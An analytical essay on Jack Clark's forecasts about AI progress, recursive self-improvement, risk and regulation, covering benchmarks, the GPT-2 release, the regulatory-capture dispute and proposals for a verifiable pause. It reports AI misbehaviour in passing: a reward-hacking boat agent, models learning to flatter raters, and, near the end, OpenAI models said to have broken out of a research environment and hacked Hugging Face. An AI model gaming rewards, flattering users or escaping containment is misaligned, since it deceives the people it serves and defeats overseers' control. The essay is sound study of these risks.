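Five months later Clark stopped using the future tense. "The singularity is here," Clark told the IMF's audience in October.

Clark again pointed to rapidly rising benchmark scores. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions across many subjects, rose from 8 per cent in January 2025 to 67.7 per cent. On FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, it rose from 2 to 94 per cent in under two years. His last example was TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first scored in the high eighties, with responses that firmly maintained some of the official answers were wrong. The physicists rechecked their work and found subtle errors in several cases, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. The result is remarkable, but this kind of rechecking favours the model because the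 physicists went back to the problems it seemed to have got wrong. They could have missed mistakes in the official answers that Astra's answers matched.

Whether any of this amounts to a singularity depends on the definition. In the speech, Clark quotes Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 of greater-than-human intelligence driving progress and creating still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Clark's definition in #480, about three weeks later, requires only that progress outrun people's understanding of it, not that machines improve themselves.

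The singularity had not begun in October by Vinge's standard, and Clark's own forecasts imply the same, because he still expected self-building AI in 2027 or 2028. He was also still using the old models. The speech includes an estimate from Anthropic's economic modelling that American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI can do a broad range of tasks and spreads quickly. That implies growth of about 7 or 8 per cent a year from a little over $30 trillion in 2025. Such growth would be extraordinary for a rich country, but China grew faster for decades and economists did not abandon their models.

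The looser definition is much easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. People have long complained that nobody can keep up with science, and in Issue 8 (2016) Clark was already recommending software to help readers with the "research paper deluge". In 2026, single results have also started arriving faster than specialists can absorb them. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. This shows that AI may speed up understanding as well as discovery, although a shorter proof isn't necessarily one that people understand.

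The claim therefore depends almost entirely on how "singularity" is defined. Clark has good evidence that AI is now making discoveries that experts struggle to digest, which is striking in itself. But the word also suggests Vinge's runaway machines, and for those he still has only a forecast.

### What has come due

By early December 2026 only one prediction in the #458 calendar had reached its date, and Clark got it right. In the IMF speech he pointed to viruses that researchers had designed from scratch with AI and to largely AI-designed drugs that were in trials. In #475 he reported that Claude Fable 5.1 completed 45.3 per cent of the tasks in a test of running a mostly automated laboratory, and that Google DeepMind had developed watermarks for AI-designed proteins, partly as a defence against bioweapons. The prediction was safe, however, because the words "highly relevant" and "potentially"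 left little room for it to be wrong, and much of this work was already under way in May.

Clark also expected that automated AI research would not arrive in 2026, and so far he has been right. Mirendil, a start-up trying to automate AI research, said in the autumn that it was closer than ever to fully autonomous self-improvement but had not reached it.

Cotra's forecast of 100 hours looks likely to be wrong. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on 20 November, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would reach 100 hours around the middle of 2027. METR used new and harder tasks, so the 27 hours isn't directly comparable with the 12 hours in #455. The laboratories also have stronger, unreleased models.

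The most important forecast has two years left. The doubt about creativity that tempered it in May is now much weaker, mainly because of results in mathematics. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns which problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) relays the view of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, that the proof's construction is completely new. In other cases it is less clear who had the original idea. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reports a dispute over OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

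Mathematics has the same weakness as the benchmarks in #455, since a computer can check a proof. Choosing which experiment to run on a language model takes messier judgement, and the evidence on it is newer and thinner. TasteVal, a benchmark from P-Zero Research, gives AI systems eight research problems and compares the experiments they design with those of 24 experts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the experts by a factor of 2.3 (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), measured by the compute that good choices save. It did so at about a thirtieth of the cost. P-Zero supplied the problems, so the test doesn't measure how well AI systems decide what is worth working on.

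This result led Clark to change his forecast. On 12 October, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 476* that he now thought full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027, having previously thought 2028 more likely. He gave no new percentage, so readers can tell that his estimate for 2027 has risen from 30 per cent, but not whether it is now 35 or 60. His old percentages also don't quite fit his description of his earlier view, because 60 per cent by the end of 2028 and 30 per cent for 2027 make the two years about equally likely.

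Evidence from inside Anthropic supports the same conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. This is much stronger evidence than Clark's own figure for lines of code because it comes from outsiders. Patel writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that they spent three months embedded in the company. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Patel, a podcaster who earlier in the year thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, now expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months.

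Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, quotes the company's warning to investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The company's official position is thus similar to Clark's, combining a measured speed-up with a forecast of a larger one.

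Clark's later issues contain one more dated forecast: he expects scores on ProgramBench to approach the maximum by the end of 2027. The benchmark asks AI systems to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy, without the source code. Every model scored zero when the benchmark came out in May, and by #478 the best fully rebuilt 18.5 per cent of the programs. Clark's wording on self-building AI has become more confident. In *Import AI 481*, Clark (2026) introduced a benchmark on 16 November by writing that AI systems "are not only going to be able to build themselves" but will also subcontract the work. The best system in that test, with $200 to spend on each task, achieved 89 per cent of a human researcher's improvement. #482 has no new odds, and its closing note describes the singularity as something "which has already begun".

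Clark has also started to apply "recursive self-improvement" to weaker cases than the one he described in May. In #478 he put the heading "What RSI looks like" on an item about Mirendil, where one researcher had trained a respectable model in three and a half months with a lot of help from AI. The project is a good example of how few people the work now needs, but a person ran it, so it wouldn't count under the definition in #455. How the forecast is scored in December 2028 will depend on which definition Clark is using by then.

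## What has Clark said about AI risk and regulation, and how has it changed?

Clark's warnings about language models go back to 2019, when he was at OpenAI and the company held back the full version of GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that wrote unusually coherent text. OpenAI published a blog post about what the technology might lead to and at first released only part of it, instead of following the usual practice of publishing a paper, the code and the model together.

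In *Import AI 375* (June 2024), Clark explained why OpenAI had initially withheld the full version of GPT-2. OpenAI had trained several versions, starting at about 120 million parameters, and had seen abilities jump with size, so its staff were already thinking about the much larger models that would follow. GPT-2 also set records on seven of eight tests without being tuned for them. OpenAI's blog post warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, post abuse and fakes on social media, and automate spam and phishing. The decision was very unpopular. Some critics called it marketing or a breach of academic norms, and others saw OpenAI's staff as clueless young people making claims about a world they didn't understand.

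### Five years after GPT-2

Clark concluded in #375 that every misuse on the list had happened, but mostly with far better models, later than he had expected and with less serious effects. The most disruptive use was probably producing low-grade text for money, which OpenAI hadn't listed. He attributed the misjudgement to OpenAI asking what an "evil OpenAI" would do. Few organisations had OpenAI's skills, and misuse spread only once products such as ChatGPT made it easy. OpenAI also had little evidence. It had compared synthetic news articles with real ones but had run no experiment on impersonation.

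He also suspects that holding GPT-2 back made other developers more eager to build and release their own versions, to prove OpenAI wrong. He names three such models, though they might have appeared anyway. His stronger argument is that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and about $250 five years later, by his estimates, and that nobody can control a technology whose price falls that fast. This is a good reason to doubt that any given level of capability will stay scarce. But a delay of a few years can be useful if people spend it preparing, and the most advanced models, which most proposed rules are about, have become much more expensive to train.

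Clark concluded from this that in policy "a little goes a long way", and that it is better to push a few ideas that would be good in any future than to bet on one detailed picture of the risk. "Policy is a ratchet", he added, because governments rarely give up powers, so whatever they get today is the least they will have later. That claim is a little overstated (the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978), but it explains why he found himself "increasingly at odds" with much of the AI safety community. He had doubts about licences for AI developers, rules that make large open models harder to release, new agencies that could hold up products, and a temporary worldwide shutdown of AI development. He cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a warning, because he thought it had discouraged the building of American reactors.

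Clark still supported one proposal from the GPT-2 post, that governments should monitor how AI spreads and affects society and measure what the systems can do. He thought this was right because so many arguments about AI policy stem from different guesses about how soon particular abilities will arrive. He had spent much of the time since then promoting the idea by testifying to Congress, asking for more money for the American standards agency NIST, and arguing for third-party testing. Unlike most of the other proposals, measurement is useful whether the danger turns out to be large or small.

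### Doubt in public

Clark wrote the GPT-2 essay during a longer period of open doubt. In August 2023, he had told readers of *Import AI 337* that he felt more confused about AI than before (Clark, 2023). He said the speed of development, the fast-changing policy debate and the arrival of the general public had produced "a kind of Rashomon world", after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. In #377, two issues after the GPT-2 essay, he explained why he was sharing his confusion and uncertainty about policy in public. The same issue covered a Microsoft system that could clone a voice from three seconds of audio. Microsoft had decided not to release it yet, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-2.

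Expressing doubt in public suits a newsletter better than a policy department, which has to tell legislators whether it supports a bill. But readers can compare the doubts Clark published with his later, more confident statements.

In an April 2025 essay (#410), Clark writes about people who go into AI policy for "eschatological" reasons, meaning they think AI could end the world. He says they often don't realise "how completely crazy they sound". He imagines an official who is already dealing that morning with a land war in Europe, possible inflation and seventeen groups planning attacks. An earnest young person with a PhD then tells the official that something like a god will arrive in two years. The official consults experts, who disagree about nearly everything and each think the others started from the wrong assumptions.

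Every response available to the official has drawbacks. Export controls anger a very large industry. A new government institute takes scarce staff from other work. Voluntary commitments mean negotiating with companies that have more people and better information, and an official who succeeds is accused of selling out to them. Legislation uses up years of political favours. If it all works, the official has prevented a disaster that most people never knew about, and can't prove it. The young person then says that these steps were the minimum and have only delayed the problem.

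Clark's essay explains why officials and those who fear superintelligence so often come away disappointed. He offers no solution, and says the essay is neither an excuse for the officials nor a criticism of the other side. He notes that when a government writes a law, companies will either fight it or try to bend it "to be as advantageous to them as possible". Six months later the White House's AI adviser accused Clark's company of doing the latter.

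The evidence of danger was also better than it had been for GPT-2. In the same issue, Clark covered a test of 322 practical questions about virology. Experts with internet access scored 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent. Answering questions is very different from making a virus, but nobody had measured anything similar when GPT-2 came out in 2019.

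### The creature in the dark

Willison, in *5 Questions for Jack Clark*, quotes Clark's promise that he and Anthropic would be "more forthright about our views on AI" in 2025. Clark (2025) kept that promise on 13 October in *Import AI 431*, which contains the text of a speech he gave to a conference in Berkeley. The speech begins with a child who sees creatures in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark says that with AI the light shows real creatures, and that some people are spending heavily to persuade everyone else that the creatures are just clothes. "What we are dealing with is a real and mysterious creature," he says, not a predictable machine.

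He has two main reasons for this. First, developers grow these systems more than they design them, by setting up the right conditions and seeing what comes out. Second, the newest systems show more "situational awareness", meaning they sometimes behave as though they know they are AI systems. Anthropic's tests of its Sonnet 4.5 model had found a jump in such behavior.

Clark illustrates the danger with a program that learned to play a boat-racing game through reinforcement learning. He and Dario Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, described it in a December 2016 blog post. The program steered the boat in circles to hit a barrel that gave points, crashing into walls and catching fire along the way, and never finished the race. The researchers wanted it to win but had rewarded it for points. Clark says that a language model rewarded for seeming helpful has the same problem.

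A study later in the issue supports him better than the boat example does. Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did, but participants rated the flattering answers about 9 per cent higher in quality. A developer who trains a model on ratings like these will teach it to flatter, even if the aim is good advice. Researchers noticed this fault and the boat's, and can change the reward, but faults that nobody notices are more worrying.

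Clark's other fear is of AI systems designing their successors. In October 2025 he thought they had begun improving "bits of the next AI", though they had been useless for this a few years earlier. He reasons that because the systems are becoming more self-aware, they will "surely eventually" consider how they would like to be designed. He says in a preamble that his argument doesn't depend on whether they are truly self-aware, because complicated behaviour that nobody can explain is frightening enough. That holds for most of the speech, but the claim that systems will consider their own design seems to require something more like a mind. It is also the kind of strong claim for which he had asked for strong evidence in #375.

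His proposals are modest in comparison. He wants AI developers to spend less time explaining their own fears and more time listening to labour groups, religious leaders and others. He says people worried about jobs should "force us to share economic data", and those worried about children, mental health or badly aligned systems should force the companies to monitor for harm and publish what they find. A company could release all this voluntarily, but a legal duty would bind its competitors too. Clark expects some crisis to come and wants the disclosure rules in place first. He also says a public crisis gives politicians "air cover for more ambitious things".

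### Sincere warning or regulatory capture?

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, answered on X the next day, quoting Clark's post that shared the speech (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when a company shapes rules to serve its own interests. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

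Sacks has a reasonable case, because large companies can pay for lawyers and safety tests more easily than small ones, so rules tend to protect whoever is already ahead. The burden multiplies if each state writes its own rules. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to back SB 53, a California law on transparency. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, accused safety groups of using one state to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Clark's writing also supports Sacks's case. If policy is a ratchet, a mild law today may lead to a strict one, and the remark about air cover can sound like a plan.

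Another item in #431 would have helped him more. A team including Microsoft researchers had used AI to design, only on computers, more than 76,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins. Some got past the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, even after the software was updated. Clark expected that some entity would eventually have to build and control the world's biggest AI model to do the screening, though sixteen months earlier he had warned against handing out that much power.

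Anthropic's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), which says the company would prefer one national standard to a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws because the ban offered nothing in their place, and the Senate rejected that ban by 99 votes to 1. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and exempts companies with revenue below $500 million a year. Amodei says Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption. Its own revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, 14 times the limit. He says harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, since tens of thousands of them were its customers.

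The exemption answers the accusation about start-ups well, but it is a weaker answer in the case of a competitor with revenue just over $500 million, which has the same duties as Anthropic and far fewer people to carry them out. Even so, publishing a safety procedure costs little compared with training a large model.

Clark could believe what he said in the speech and still profit from it, so proving his sincerity wouldn't settle whether the policies are good. Some evidence does bear on his motives. He was writing about misbehaving boats and dangerous language models years before Anthropic existed, although critics were already calling the GPT-2 decision marketing. In 2024 he argued against licences and against burdens on open models, the two policies an established company would most want if it were trying to shut out rivals. Anthropic's private requests to lawmakers would be stronger evidence.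 The accusation would be hard to sustain if the company's drafts and amendments to bills consistently put more of the cost on Anthropic than on smaller companies, and hard to deny if they moved thresholds to catch a particular competitor.

Drawing on long experience of judging what companies say, Albergotti (2025) concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

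The argument returned in August 2026, after Sacks had left the post. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Amodei responded to criticism from the investor Gavin Baker by writing that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Sacks then compared an AI regulator to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and said it would cause long delays and handicap the United States against China. Kahn points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. He concedes that chains probably find compliance easier, but argues that the public is still better off with food safety rules. The restaurant comparison works best for basic safety rules and less well for a regulator that must approve every new model, which is what Sacks was objecting to.

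### Looking for a brake

Clark's position moved furthest in 2026. In the Oxford lecture he printed in #458, he said it "would likely be a good thing" to "elegantly slow" AI and give people time to adapt, if that were possible. But without global coordination, he said, the companies and countries building AI would keep racing, with commercial and political rivalry overshadowing the danger to humanity.

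Two weeks later he and his colleague Marina Favaro developed the idea in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They want the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. A real pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. They compare this to arms control but think it is harder, because a training run uses general-purpose equipment and is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Whoever cheats could take the lead. Clark's coverage of distributed training suggests that hiding a run may get easier still.

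A headline the next day said that Anthropic "urges a global pause on development", which is a stronger claim than the essay makes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, makes the conditions clear in the article itself. She also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed for its share offering the week before, and that some observers suspected hype. A warning that a product may become uncontrollably powerful can attract investors, so the timing is consistent with either a sincere warning or hype.

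Clark told the BBC that month that AI companies can accelerate but have no "brake pedal" (The Interview, *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder*, 2026). He imagined a future in which the world keeps the benefits of AI for biology and medicine but pauses AI research while society adjusts. He also told the BBC's Newsnight, in a report that MyJoyOnline reprinted, that the world would "eventually" need new regulations to have confidence in these systems, but he didn't say which ones.

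In August, Clark reported in *Import AI 467* that about 1,300 employees of the main Western AI laboratories had asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, as well as chief scientists and co-founders from several companies. Clark didn't say whether he had signed. He described a collective action problem in which each company fears losing ground if it slows down alone, and added that some levels of intelligence might be "for now, too dangerous to reach for".

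Two years earlier, Clark had listed a temporary worldwide shutdown among the ideas to be wary of. He still isn't calling for one, but he now wants there to be a way to carry one out, mainly because he expects AI systems to start building their successors soon. He had left this possibility open in #375, where he wrote that if the technology kept improving as he expected, "significant regulatory actions" might be necessary, and that nobody had worked out how much freedom would be lost as a result.

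Clark has supported measurement and disclosure throughout, from the 2019 request that governments monitor AI to the 2025 demand that companies publish their data. But their purpose has changed from informing governments to verifying that developers have stopped training. A government can measure AI's abilities without acting on the results. Checking that every large developer has stopped training would require inspectors to have access to data centres in rival countries, and somebody would have to punish cheats. Any authority that did this would need a great deal of power, which by Clark's own account of the ratchet would be hard to take back. The June essay raises the question of who would adjudicate but does not answer it.

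### The case against building it at all

Some critics think Clark is sincere and object to Anthropic for that reason. Albergotti quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but calls the company hypocritical. Shapira argues that by building AI while working on its safety, Anthropic makes the problem look manageable and "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and was debating against Shapira, is less critical of Anthropic and considers it well placed to work on the problem. He still thinks it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

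Clark answers by pointing to competition between companies. The June essay says one laboratory could pause immediately, but this "accomplishes much less" because another company would take the lead. If the new leader were less careful, everyone might be less safe. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

This is a fair description of the trap, but every company in the race can say the same, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. It has also become less willing to stop alone. Nolan reports that in February 2026 it dropped its central promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". Stopping alone may not slow the race, but a company that gave up billions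 of dollars to do it would make its warnings much harder to dismiss as marketing.

Kahn reports that OpenAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, did pause parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a research environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Some of OpenAI's largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August while it added new controls. So individual companies can pause training after an accident, but OpenAI was repairing its own security, and its pause didn't slow other companies.
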